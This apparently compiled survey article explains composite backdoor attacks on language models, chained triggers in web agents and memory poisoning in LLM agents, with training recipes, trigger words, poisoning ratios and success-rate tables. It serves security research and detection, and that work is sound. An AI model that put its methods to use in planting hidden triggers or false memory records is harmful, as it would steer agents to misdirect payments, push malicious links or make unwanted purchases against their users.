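# Composite Backdoors and Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents: Mechanisms, Success Rates and Detection

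## How an LLM agent works and where it can be poisoned

An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, calls a tool such as a mail program or a web browser, reads the result and chooses again. Many agents also have persistent memory, which they write to in one session and read from in later ones. An assistant can use this memory to recall a customer's preferences or reuse a solution from last month.

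An attacker can compromise an agent through its model or its memory. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Memory poisoning causes an agent to store records that later steer its behaviour for an attacker. In either case the agent usually works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. Some published success rates are very high. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits*, a survey by Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues (2025), lists 100 percent for one backdoor. However, researchers count quite different events as success.

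### One request, step by step

An office assistant, for example, might read a purchasing manager's email and remember details about suppliers. When the manager asks it to pay this month's invoice from Northgate, a fictional supplier, the software around the model first searches the persistent memory and fetches a few records that look relevant, such as Northgate's usual invoice date and bank account. The software then puts these records, the manager's request and the operator's standing instructions into the model's context, which is the text the model can read at that moment.

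The model then plans to find the invoice, check the amount and prepare the payment. It calls the mail tool, and the text of Northgate's email enters the context too. The model reads the email, calls the payment tool and tells the manager what it has done. Finally, the agent saves something to memory, perhaps a note that Northgate has a new contact person.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, a framework for testing backdoors at each stage of an agent's work, write this loop as equations. Let $q$ be the request, $x_t$ the visible context at step $t$, and $s_t$ the agent's internal state, such as logs and memory indices. One step then produces a plan $p_t$, some retrieved content $m_t$ and a tool output $o_t$:

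$$p_t = P(q, x_t, s_t), \qquad m_t = M(q, x_t, s_t, p_t), \qquad o_t = T(q, x_t, s_t, p_t, m_t)$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t \cup \{p_t, m_t, o_t\}$$

The order can vary, since some agents search their memory several times in one step. The second line matters for security because everything a step produces becomes input to the next one, and the equation has no term for where a piece of text came from. A false sentence in Northgate's email is therefore in the model's input alongside the manager's own words when it makes its next plan. With a GPT-based model, Feng and colleagues found that triggers persisted through the workflow in 44 percent of attacks on planning, 60 percent of attacks on tools and 78 percent of attacks on memory.

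A second, slower loop connects the sessions. In the model of *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, the agent reads its memory before session $n$ and writes to it after the session ends:

$$c_n = \rho(M_{n-1}, q_n), \qquad M_n = U(M_{n-1}, \tau_n)$$

Here $M_n$ is the memory after session $n$, $c_n$ the retrieved content, $\rho$ the retrieval method, $\tau_n$ the full trace of the session, and $U$ the procedure that turns that trace into records. $U$ may extract facts, summarise or merge. Because the trace includes tool outputs, a claim in an email the agent reads on Monday can be stored as a record and reach the model on Thursday, when the email itself is no longer in its context.

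Some products save memories before a session ends. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, distinguish assistants in which the model itself calls a memory tool from those in which a separate manager program monitors the conversation and selects what to keep. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, divide the stored content into facts, past experiences with their outcomes, and procedures that the agent can load and follow. They regard procedures as the more damaging target, because a procedure directly governs what the agent does, while a fact only informs its reasoning.

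### How an agent finds a record

Most memories grow too large to read in full, so the agent needs a way to pick out a handful of records. The common method uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes a vector for every record when it stores it, computes another for the incoming request, and fetches the $k$ records whose vectors lie nearest. The usual measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

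$$\text{sim}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A request to pay Northgate scores as similar to a record about Northgate's bank account even when the two share few words. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that this kind of retrieval ranks records by similarity and never checks whether they can be trusted, so a convincing false record can rank as high as a genuine one. The false record can remain unused for weeks until the user makes a request like the one the attacker had in mind. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) gives ordinary office requests as examples, such as sending an email or scheduling a meeting.

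Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* that retrieval may also weigh shared keywords, recency or an importance score. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two alternatives to embeddings. In one, a second language model selects the relevant records. In the other, which they say ChatGPT uses, every stored record goes into the context. Dash and colleagues attacked two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes copies its memory into the standing instructions at the start of each session, while OpenClaw fetches records only when the model calls a search tool. If an agent puts all its memory into the context, an attacker doesn't have to get the poisoned record retrieved.

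### Backdoors, triggers and false records

The trigger of a backdoor may be a single odd word or some other feature of the input. *Lethe* (2025), a method for removing backdoors from models, also covers attacks triggered by a topic or a sentence structure, and *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger. Each such word or feature is a trigger key. A composite backdoor activates only when all its trigger keys occur in their assigned places or order. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the idea for language models by placing the keys in different parts of the prompt, mainly with one key in each of two parts.

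Suppose someone has trained the office assistant's model to change the payee when an email's subject line contains a certain phrase and the manager's request also names a foreign currency. A tester who tries either condition alone sees a normal payment. Requiring both also helps the attacker because users are much less likely to trigger the backdoor by chance.

Memory poisoning needs no change to the model. A false record might state that Northgate has moved its account to another bank, and a model with no backdoor would then send the money there. The harm can also be spread across several records. The MemPoison benchmark of July 2026, unrelated to an attack of the same name from May, includes cases in which each record looks plausible and the damage occurs only when the agent retrieves them together (*MemPoison* (2026)). Such records resemble a composite trigger stored in memory, and a filter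 that examines records one at a time misses them.

An LLM agent can be poisoned in two places: the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the agent's stored records. A backdoor in the weights is copied along with the model and survives a complete wipe of the memory. A false record remains when the model is replaced. It is usually readable text, so it is easier to inspect than the weights, but Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that deleting the visible entry can leave copies in summaries and indices.

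The two attacks do not correspond exactly to the two places. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack that Lin and colleagues include in their survey, behaves like a backdoor but is planted in the store. The attacker adds records and optimises them so that a trigger causes the agent to retrieve them. An attack can also use both places. For instance, a backdoored model can use a stored record as one of its trigger keys and stay harmless until that record exists. There are fewer measurements of such combinations. Feng and colleagues compromise one component at a time, and each of the seven attacks they compare enters at a single stage.

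### Prompt injection and poisoned document collections

In prompt injection, which is better known than memory poisoning, the attacker puts text into something the agent reads, and the model treats the text as an instruction. The effect normally ends with the session. David Kasabji of the company Conscia, interviewed by O'Flaherty (2026) for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, says memory poisoning differs because a planted memory may come back weeks later, in a conversation that the attacker has nothing to do with. Dash and colleagues likewise write that an injected prompt has to be in the context every time it is to work, while memory poisoning needs one successful write.

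Prompt injection and memory poisoning overlap in practice. An email that plants a record in memory often does so through a prompt injection aimed at the memory writer. But Dash and colleagues also describe emails and documents that contain no instructions, only a false statement that reads like useful information. The agent stores the statement because its own rules require it to keep useful information. A filter that looks for hidden commands would miss such a text.

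Poisoning an agent's memory differs from poisoning a fixed document collection, which a system searches to answer questions but never writes to. An attacker who slips a false document into such a collection knows exactly what text will be searched. Text bound for agent memory first passes through a memory writer, which shortens and rephrases it and may drop the words that would have matched a later request. Zang and colleagues measured this loss for four existing attacks on four memory systems. Retrieval succeeded in 93.1 percent of cases when they placed the attacker's text directly in the store, and in 77.9 percent when the same text went through the memory writer first. Rewriting can also help the attacker, because it may turn a doubtful claim from a stranger's email into a plain statement in the agent's own notes.

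### Who the attacker is

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what access the attacker had. A supply-chain attacker trains or supplies the model or tools that the victim deploys. A content attacker controls only material the agent reads, such as a web page, email or document. A query-only attacker can only send ordinary requests to an agent whose memory is shared with other users. A store editor can write directly to the memory database.

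| Attacker | What the attacker must control | In the office example |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain | The model's training, or a model or tool that the victim installs | Publishes a mail-handling model with a backdoor in it |
| Content | Something the agent will read | Sends an email with false bank details for Northgate |
| Query-only | An ordinary account on an agent with shared memory | Asks the company's common assistant questions that leave false notes behind |
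| Store editor | Write access to the memory database | Inserts the false record by hand |

The content attacker has the least access. In the version that Pulipaka and colleagues study, this attacker cannot see the weights, the standing instructions, the retrieval method or the existing records, and is absent from the later session in which the record affects the agent. They nevertheless got false records into several commercial assistants. The query-only attacker appears in MINJA, a 2025 attack in which the attacker's requests lead the agent to write the malicious record itself. MINJA depends on a shared store, a condition that Dash and colleagues exclude from their own study as too generous to the attacker. AgentPoison assumes the attacker is a store editor. Lin and colleagues report that it succeeds at least 80 percent of the time, but this rate does not measure how often a false record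 would get into the store by other means.

### What the rates measure

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the event that the study defines as success occurred:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{trials in which the defined event occurred}}{\text{all trials}}$$

For backdoors the event is usually the hidden behaviour, and the trials all contain the trigger. This says nothing about how the model behaves without it, which is the job of the false trigger rate:

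$$\text{false trigger rate} = \frac{\text{trials without the full trigger that show the backdoor behaviour}}{\text{all trials without the full trigger}}$$

Two keys give four combinations, three of which should produce normal behaviour. The informative trials are those with exactly one key. A test set of mostly inputs with no key will make almost any composite backdoor look precise.

Memory poisoning has to pass through three stages, and each has its own denominator:

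$$\text{write rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that stored the false record}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

$$\text{retrieval rate} = \frac{\text{later queries that fetched the stored false record}}{\text{later queries made while it was in the store}}$$

$$\text{use rate} = \frac{\text{cases in which the agent acted on the false record}}{\text{cases with the false record in context}}$$

If $W$, $R$ and $U$ stand for successful writing, retrieval and harmful use, and each attempt gets one later query, the end-to-end rate is the product of the conditional rates:

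$$\Pr(W \cap R \cap U) = \Pr(W)\,\Pr(R \mid W)\,\Pr(U \mid W \cap R)$$

In an invented example, an attacker sends one email to each of 100 copies of the office assistant. Sixty copies store the false bank details, a write rate of 60 percent. When the manager next pays Northgate, 45 of those 60 fetch the record, a retrieval rate of 75 percent, and 27 of those 45 send the money to the wrong account, a use rate of 60 percent. The end-to-end rate is 27 percent because it is measured over all 100 copies, including those where the write failed.

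How much the choice of denominator matters is clear from InjecMEM, an attack that needs a single interaction with the agent. Lin and colleagues give its success rate on one memory system as 76.6 percent when the false record has been retrieved, and 35.6 percent jointly. If both figures come from the same trials, the record reached the context in only about 46 percent of them. Labels are no guide here, because the same abbreviation can stand for different things:

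| Study | Label in the study | Event counted | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | ASR | The malicious instruction is in the store after the session | Write rate |
| Dash and colleagues | RSR | A later session reflects the instruction, given a successful write | Retrieval rate × use rate |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | AUR | Behaviour reflects the record, given that it is in context | Use rate |
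| Zang and colleagues | AUR | Behaviour meets the attacker's goal after all three stages | End-to-end rate |

Multiplying published rates is risky for the same reason. Zang and colleagues report average rates of 76.1 percent for writing, 94.2 percent for retrieval and 73.4 percent end to end. The first two multiply to 71.7 percent, which is already less than the end-to-end rate. Their retrieval rate counts any record derived from the attacker's text, whether or not the harmful part survived, so it is not conditional on a successful write and should not be multiplied by the write rate.

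Even a correct end-to-end rate covers only one later query, but a stored record can be retrieved many times. In the invented example, a stored record leads to a wrong payment in 45 percent of later requests. If five such requests were independent, at least one would go wrong in about 95 percent of the assistants that hold the record, and in 57 percent of all those attacked. The requests are unlikely to be fully independent, since an assistant that ignored the record once will probably ignore it again. The true figure for all attacked assistants would then fall between 27 and 57 percent.

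## Composite triggers: several keys in one prompt

Hai Huang, Zhengyu Zhao and colleagues described the Composite Backdoor Attack in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023). They assume a supply-chain attacker who fine-tunes an open model for a popular task and publishes it. The attacker wants the model to be accurate on ordinary prompts, so that people adopt it, and to activate the backdoor only on the full trigger.

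### How the attacker trains the model

Many prompts have separate parts. The template of Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers, divides each prompt into an instruction, such as "Detect the sentiment of the sentence", and an input, which is the sentence itself. In the general form of the attack, a prompt has $n$ components, $p_1$ to $p_n$, and the trigger has $n$ keys, $\delta_1$ to $\delta_n$. Each component of the triggered prompt is then

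$$p_i^{\text{trig}} = h_i(p_i, \delta_i) \qquad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n$$

The function $h_i$ adds key $i$ to component $i$. For text, this means inserting a word somewhere in the component. On Emotion, a dataset of short messages with six possible labels, Huang and colleagues used the word "instantly" as the instruction key and "frankly" as the input key. The attacker's chosen output was the label "joy".

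The attacker then fine-tunes the model on three kinds of examples. A clean example is an unaltered prompt with its correct answer. A positive example has all the keys in place and the attacker's output as its answer. A negative example contains only some of the keys and keeps the correct answer. Training looks for the weights $\mathbf{w}$ that minimise the sum of three losses:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}} \; \big[ L_{\text{clean}}(\mathbf{w}) + L_{\text{pos}}(\mathbf{w}) + L_{\text{neg}}(\mathbf{w}) \big], \qquad L_D(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(f_{\mathbf{w}}(x),\, y\big)$$

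Each of the three losses is an average over one set of examples, $D$. For a prompt $x$ with the answer $y$, $f_{\mathbf{w}}(x)$ is the model's output and $\ell$ is the usual training loss, which grows as the output gets further from $y$. The clean term keeps the model useful, the positive term teaches it the backdoor, and the negative term penalises it for activating the backdoor on an incomplete trigger. The three terms have no separate weights. Huang and colleagues adjust their balance by changing the number of negative examples per positive one.

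### Why the model needs negative examples

If the attacker leaves out the negative term, nearly every training example containing "frankly" is positive. A model that outputs "joy" whenever "frankly" appears then fits the data about as well as one that requires both words, so training does not favour the stricter rule.

Huang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in this way and got what was nearly a one-word backdoor, triggered by the input key alone. With positive examples equal to 10 percent of the dataset, the false trigger rate was 99.96 percent when only the input key was present and 1.86 percent when only the instruction key was present. A tester who tried only the instruction key would have concluded that the composite trigger worked as designed.

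The number of partial triggers that negative examples have to cover grows quickly with $n$. Each key is either present or absent, which makes $2^n$ combinations. One of them has all the keys and is the real trigger, and another has none and is a clean prompt. That leaves

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \binom{n}{k} = 2^n - 2$$

With two keys there are two partial triggers. With three keys there are six:

- $\delta_1$ alone
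- $\delta_2$ alone
- $\delta_3$ alone
- $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$
- $\delta_1$ and $\delta_3$
- $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$

### Keys in the wrong component

The formula assumes that a key can appear only in its own component, but a word can appear anywhere in a prompt, and Huang and colleagues found that the model was not very sensitive to its position. Adding negative examples for each key alone in its proper place stopped the single-key activations. But the backdoor still fired in 44.25 percent of trials with both keys in the instruction and 22.62 percent with both in the input, although the two keys had never shared a component in training.

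They therefore added three more negative sets: both keys in the instruction, both keys in the input, and the two keys swapped. The table gives the false trigger rates, in percent, for LLaMA-7B on Emotion with positive examples at 10 percent. A false trigger here means that the model answers "joy" to a message with a different correct label.

| Keys in the test prompt | No negative sets | Two negative sets | Five negative sets |
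|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction key alone, in the instruction | 1.86 | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| Input key alone, in the input | 99.96 | 2.61 | 1.66 |
| Both keys in the instruction | 95.22 | 44.25 | 1.42 |
| Both keys in the input | 100.00 | 22.62 | 1.74 |
| Keys swapped | 93.95 | 3.01 | 1.23 |
| Input key alone, in the instruction | 93.83 | 3.04 | 1.42 |
| Instruction key alone, in the input | 2.06 | 2.33 | 1.15 |

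Huang and colleagues used the two arrangements at the bottom of the table only for testing, because the rates were already low without training on them. The residual rates in the last column are probably ordinary misclassification, since an unpoisoned LLaMA-7B wrongly outputs "joy" in 2.2 to 3.0 percent of the same trials.

If each key occurs at most once, these seven arrangements are the only ones possible for two keys besides the real trigger and the clean prompt. Each key can be absent or in either component, which gives $3^2 = 9$ arrangements in total. For $n$ keys and $n$ components, the number excluding the real trigger and the clean prompt is $(n+1)^n - 2$, or 62 for three keys. Not all of these need their own training set, but the large number explains why Huang and colleagues warn that dividing a prompt into many components makes it hard to prevent every false activation. For three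 components, they suggest treating two as one segment and applying the two-part method twice, but they did not test this.

The poisoning ratio in this attack also understates how much data the attacker alters, because it counts only positive examples and leaves out the negative sets. Emotion has 16,000 training examples, so a ratio of 3 percent means 480 positives. Each of the five negative sets is the same size by default, which adds 2,400 examples and brings the total to 2,880, equal to 18 percent of the original dataset. At a ratio of 10 percent, the total is 9,600, or 60 percent. This doesn't hinder a supply-chain attacker, whose training data nobody else inspects, but the attack would be much harder for someone who could only slip a few examples into another company's dataset.

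With fewer negative examples, the backdoor fires more often when some keys are missing. When Huang and colleagues halved each negative set for GPT-J-6B, another open model, at a ratio of 3 percent, the false trigger rate for the instruction key alone rose from 3.44 percent to 35.11 percent.

### Results on text

On Emotion, the ASR is the share of prompts with both keys in place that the model labels "joy". Unpoisoned models already label about 16 percent of these prompts "joy". The next table shows the ASR for three sizes of LLaMA, followed in brackets by the highest false trigger rate among the seven incorrect arrangements. All figures are percentages.

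| Positive ratio | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unpoisoned) | 16.5 (3.0) | 15.9 (2.5) | 16.1 (1.8) |
| 1 | 28.1 (16.7) | 70.0 (24.4) | 50.8 (39.4) |
| 3 | 100.0 (2.1) | 89.9 (3.6) | 96.5 (2.9) |
| 5 | 98.3 (0.7) | 100.0 (1.5) | 50.3 (0.9) |
| 10 | 99.9 (1.7) | 98.2 (2.7) | 100.0 (1.2) |
| 15 | 100.0 (2.1) | 99.7 (2.5) | 99.8 (1.0) |

The best-known result is for LLaMA-7B at a 3 percent poisoning rate, where the ASR was 100 percent and false trigger rates were at most 2.06 percent. Accuracy on clean prompts was 93.03 percent, about one point higher than that of the unpoisoned model, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. At a 1 percent poisoning rate, the ASR was only 28.1 percent, less than 12 points above the unpoisoned baseline.

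At that low ratio, one key was also sometimes enough to trigger the backdoor. In LLaMA-30B, the input key alone triggered it in 39.4 percent of trials, but the instruction key alone hardly ever did. In LLaMA-13B, the instruction key had the stronger effect on its own, at 17.0 percent against 4.8 percent for the input key. A defender therefore has to test each key separately, because the key more likely to trigger the backdoor on its own differs between models.

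LLaMA-30B is the odd case, with an ASR of 96.5 percent at a ratio of 3 percent, 50.3 percent at 5 percent and 100 percent at 10 percent. Huang and colleagues suggest that at low ratios a model sometimes learns the negative examples too well and begins to treat the keys as a sign not to fire. The low false trigger rates at 5 percent fit this explanation, as does the fact that five of the seven models tested on Emotion did worse at 5 percent than at 3, although the drop was small in two of them. They averaged three evaluations for each figure, which would not by itself show how much the result varies between training runs.

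They also conclude that larger models are harder to attack, because LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-30B needed higher poisoning ratios for stable results. The evidence for this is weak. At a ratio of 1 percent, both larger models had a higher ASR than LLaMA-7B, and the only support for a size effect is a few uneven figures from one dataset.

Two further text tasks gave similar results at a ratio of 10 percent. On a Twitter dataset, the attack succeeded if the model labelled a tweet "Normal" whether or not it was hateful. On Alpaca, it succeeded if the model ended its answer with a fixed sentence inviting the user to click a malicious link. The ASR was almost 100 percent on all three datasets for five models of 6 to 7 billion parameters, with false trigger rates near zero.

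### Images and text together

Huang and colleagues then tried models that read an image and a question. One key was a small red patch in the centre of the image, and the other was the word "perhaps" in the question. Because the patch can't appear in the text, the only negative examples they needed were those with just one of the two keys. They used 80,000 training examples each from VQA, a dataset of short questions about pictures, and LLaVA, which contains longer visual conversations. The attack succeeded on VQA if the model answered "nothing", and on LLaVA if it added the same malicious sentence as on Alpaca.

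At a poisoning ratio of 10 percent, the ASR was above 92 percent and the false trigger rates were below 10 percent in every test. At lower ratios, the models were less reliable at requiring both triggers. With a ratio of 1 percent, LLaMA-7B on VQA had an ASR of 88.97 percent, but it also gave the attacker's answer in 21.88 percent of trials with the word alone. At 5 percent, these figures were 95.70 and 6.00 percent. The patch alone almost never triggered the backdoor, whereas the word alone triggered it in more than 60 percent of trials in some settings. Huang and colleagues think this is because a meaningful word gives a language model a stronger signal than a meaningless square.

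All of these tests used classification or instruction-following tasks with a single reply, and none involved an agent that calls tools or reads their results. The experiments also used at most two components. Huang and colleagues put three or four keys into those two components and report an ASR close to 100 percent, but they give no false trigger rates for these versions, so it's unclear whether the model needed every key.

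### What the second key gains

A one-word trigger reaches nearly the same ASR with less effort. At a ratio of 1 percent, "frankly" alone had an ASR of 92.4 percent on LLaMA-7B, against 28.1 for the composite version. In return for the harder training, the attacker gets fewer accidental activations. If each key occurs by chance in 1 percent of prompts, and the two are independent, both occur in

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

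or 1 prompt in 10,000. Over a million prompts, this means about 100 accidental activations instead of 10,000.

The calculation could underestimate false activations for two reasons. First, words that suit the same kind of request tend to occur together. If the second key appeared in 20 percent of prompts that contain the first, both would appear in one of every 500 prompts. Second, one key alone may sometimes activate the backdoor. Under the original assumptions, about 2 percent of prompts contain exactly one key. If the backdoor fired on only 1 percent of those, it would produce about two false activations per 10,000 prompts, twice as many as would come from prompts that contain both keys by chance.

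*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports tests of a tool-using agent with a backdoor that fires on combinations of words. Across three models, one-word triggers fired on 0.8 to 1.2 percent of 5,000 general-purpose queries, two-word triggers on 0.2 to 0.3 percent and five-word triggers on 0.1 percent. The ASR stayed above 94 percent in every configuration. Going from one word to two cut false activations to about a quarter, a much smaller reduction than the hundredfold one in the idealised calculation. Few of these ordinary queries are likely to have contained part of the trigger, so the figures do not show how the agent would respond to a prompt containing only some of the trigger words.

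Huang and colleagues also claim that a composite trigger is harder to notice. They measured the change in perplexity, a score of how unexpected a text is to a language model. On the Emotion dataset, one inserted word raised the perplexity of the instruction by 505, and two words raised it by 1,601. Spreading the keys therefore helps against a filter that examines each component separately. For the whole prompt, the composite version raised perplexity by 27.0, compared with 30.5 when both words were in the instruction and 22.3 when both were in the input. On the Twitter data, the composite version raised perplexity slightly more than either alternative. These whole-prompt results don't support their conclusion that the attack is stealthier however the filter works, although the existing defences they tried failed against it.

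### Later versions

The most common later version of the attack drops the feature that made the original composite, which was training on examples that contain only some of the triggers. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, puts a made-up word, a topic phrase and a phrase stating the year into the same instruction. Its training data consists of prompts with the triggers and prompts without them, and the paper describes no examples with only some of them. Across four models, the attack success rate (ASR) was 96 to 100 percent for a wrong sentiment label, 63 to 91 percent for a slanted answer, 82 to 90 percent for a forced refusal and 85 to 94 percent for a harmful answer. For harmful answers, the rate without any trigger was already 9 to 51 percent.

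Li and colleagues compare prompts containing all three phrases with prompts containing none, so their results cannot show that the backdoor needs all three. The earlier experiment without negative examples suggests that it may not. In a separate attack on the same models, the made-up word alone produced slanted answers in 65 to 92 percent of trials, about the same range as the three phrases together, while the year phrase alone did so in 5 to 13 percent. The made-up word may therefore cause most of the effect. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which proposes a defence, still uses a three-trigger attack and keeps the benchmark's name for it.

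Without testing partial triggers, researchers cannot rule out that such a model has a multi-trigger backdoor, which any one of several triggers can activate. *LoRAScan* (2026) lists this as a separate type of attack, and *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) studies how multiple triggers in one model strengthen one another. Some incomplete triggers also fire less readily than "frankly" did. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), a model with a three-word trigger phrase gave the attacker's label in 99.23 percent of trials with the whole phrase and in 20.94 percent with just one of its words.

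Other researchers kept the negative examples. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes models built to test backdoor detection methods, with pairs of short phrases as keys. *MetaBackdoor* combines a content key with a minimum input length and trains on all four combinations of the two conditions. The content key still tended to dominate the weaker length signal, so the researchers had to choose training examples near the length threshold to make the model learn both conditions.

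Keys can also depend on a prompt's meaning. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), one test model shows a political slant only when the user claims an official federal affiliation and the prompt meets further conditions. About 5 percent of the training examples contain the trigger, and about another 5 percent are near misses with ordinary answers. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) use the original composite attack, among others, to slant a model's opinions. Their attacker is the company that builds the model and can poison as much of the training data as it likes. Across the attacks they tested, backdoors triggered by a topic were generally better at producing negative opinions than those triggered by particular words, and both kinds had trouble producing positive ones.

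## Triggers spread over steps, tools and sessions

The first backdoors made for agents used a single trigger. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) sorts them by the harm they do and by where the trigger appears, either in the user's request or in something the agent reads while it works. Every form was effective in experiments on two collections of agent tasks, AgentInstruct and ToolBench. *BadAgent* (2024) found that such backdoors are hard for developers to notice and that fine-tuning the model again on clean data had limited success in removing them.

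### Keys that arrive one step at a time

The Composite Backdoor Attack needs all its keys in one prompt. An agent reads new text after every action, so an attacker can also spread the keys over several steps. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe a backdoor whose first key is in the user's request and whose later keys are in the pages the agent sees as it works. They assume a supply-chain attacker who offers an agent trained for a particular job, such as online shopping.

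The attack was tested in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the attacker wants the agent to buy the most expensive item. Before training, the attacker explores the shop, finds that item, records the steps needed to buy it and picks out words along the way that are unique to it. These words become the later keys. The attacker doesn't have to change anything in the shop, because the agent's own malicious actions lead it to the pages that contain these keys.

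For a chain of keys $tr_1, tr_2, \dots, tr_N$, the agent takes the $k$-th malicious action at step $t$ if this condition holds:

$$C_k(t) \equiv (tr_k \in o_t) \wedge \big(\{tr_1, \dots, tr_{k-1}\} = \mathbb{T}_{\text{seen}}\big)$$

Here $o_t$ is the text that has just reached the agent, which for the first key is the request itself. $\mathbb{T}_{\text{seen}}$ is the set of keys that the agent has already seen and acted on. A key can enter this set only after all the earlier keys have, so the keys have to come in sequence.

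Qiu and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as three policies, or rules for choosing the next action, which a single trained model follows:

$$\pi^*(a) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{mal},k}(a) & \text{if } C_k(t) \text{ holds for some } k \\ \pi_{\text{rollback}}(a) & \text{if a key has appeared but no } C_k(t) \text{ holds} \\ \pi_{\text{benign}}(a) & \text{if no key has appeared} \end{cases}$$

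The benign policy does the user's task, and the malicious policy carries out the next step of the attack. If the chain breaks, the rollback policy abandons the attack and returns the agent to normal behaviour. The attacker teaches the model these policies with four kinds of training data:

| Training data | What the agent has seen | Action it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | An ordinary task, up to any step | The expert's next action |
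| Full chain | All the keys so far, in order | The next malicious action |
| Interrupted chain | The earlier keys in order, but not the next one | Rollback |
| Out of order | A later key without one of the earlier ones | Rollback |

The interrupted and out-of-order examples serve the same purpose as the negative examples in the Composite Backdoor Attack. Qiu and colleagues trained on all six partial triggers but needed far fewer of these examples. For the third step, the mixing ratio was 0.15 for the full chain and 0.142 for the six partial triggers combined. In the earlier attack, the five negative sets combined were five times as large as the positive set. Perhaps a model can distinguish a request from a shop page more easily than one part of a prompt from another.

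The tests covered four text models on 393 trajectories, which are records of an agent's steps through a task. AgentLM-7B and AgentEvol-7B had already been trained on WebShop, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were general-purpose models. The ASR at each step is the share of trajectories in which the agent took the malicious action after seeing all the keys up to that point. A false trigger is a malicious action the agent took when at least one of those keys was missing. All figures are percentages.

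| Model | ASR, step 1 | ASR, step 2 | ASR, step 3 | Highest false trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| AgentEvol-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99 | 98 | 95 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 95 | 100 | 0 |

The 4 percent occurred when AgentLM-7B saw only the third key. The ASRs appear to be rates for separate steps, since Qwen3-8B could not have reached 100 percent at step 3 if its failures at step 2 still counted. A complete attack would succeed less often. If failures at different steps are independent, Llama-3.1-8B would finish the chain in

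$$0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.95 \approx 0.92$$

or 92 percent of attempts.

Even with no false trigger in 393 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Qiu and colleagues also trained AgentLM-7B with a different first key and a different goal, buying something in a certain price range. This version took the third malicious action in 20 percent of trajectories that contained the first two keys but not the third. Its average false trigger rate was only 2 percent because the other partial triggers almost never worked.

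A chain of three keys protects less against accidental activation than three unrelated keys would, because the first key alone triggers the first malicious action, which takes the agent to a page containing the second key. A shopper who happened to type the first key would therefore probably set off the whole attack. This is unlikely with "tq", the rare string that Qiu and colleagues used in their main tests. They also tried the ordinary word "exactly" and report a false trigger rate of zero, but they would not have counted a shopper who typed "exactly" by chance, because that word is the complete trigger for step 1. The later keys mainly stop the attack from continuing on the wrong page, for example if the shop no longer sells the item.

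The ASR at step 3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, is 100 percent in a summary table but 75 percent in the detailed table. The summary's figures for this model are all identical to those for AgentLM-7B, so a copying error seems likely and 75 percent is the safer figure to use.

### Why some backdoored agents did better at ordinary tasks

Qiu and colleagues found that backdoor training often made agents better at the user's own task. They compared each original model with a version fine-tuned only on the clean data and a backdoored version. Each table cell gives the percentage of tasks completed by these three versions, in that order. In one test the shop returned an empty page in the first round, and in another it returned a random page with probability 0.3 during the task.

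| Model | Normal shop | Empty first page | Random pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 38 / 56 / 68 | 0 / 59 / 61 | 26 / 39 / 47 |
| AgentEvol-7B | 80 / 78 / 80 | 0 / 55 / 78 | 58 / 55 / 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 / 6 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 / 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 / 18 / 10 | 1 / 22 / 10 | 1 / 8 / 7 |

The rollback examples are the most plausible explanation. Nearly every page in an expert's purchase record is one the expert wanted, so these records give the agent little practice at recovering. The interrupted and out-of-order examples put the agent on unexpected pages and teach it to recover, which also helps when a page is empty or wrong. The clean data helps too, because Qiu and colleagues cut each expert trajectory into steps and trained the agent to choose the right action from every point in the task.

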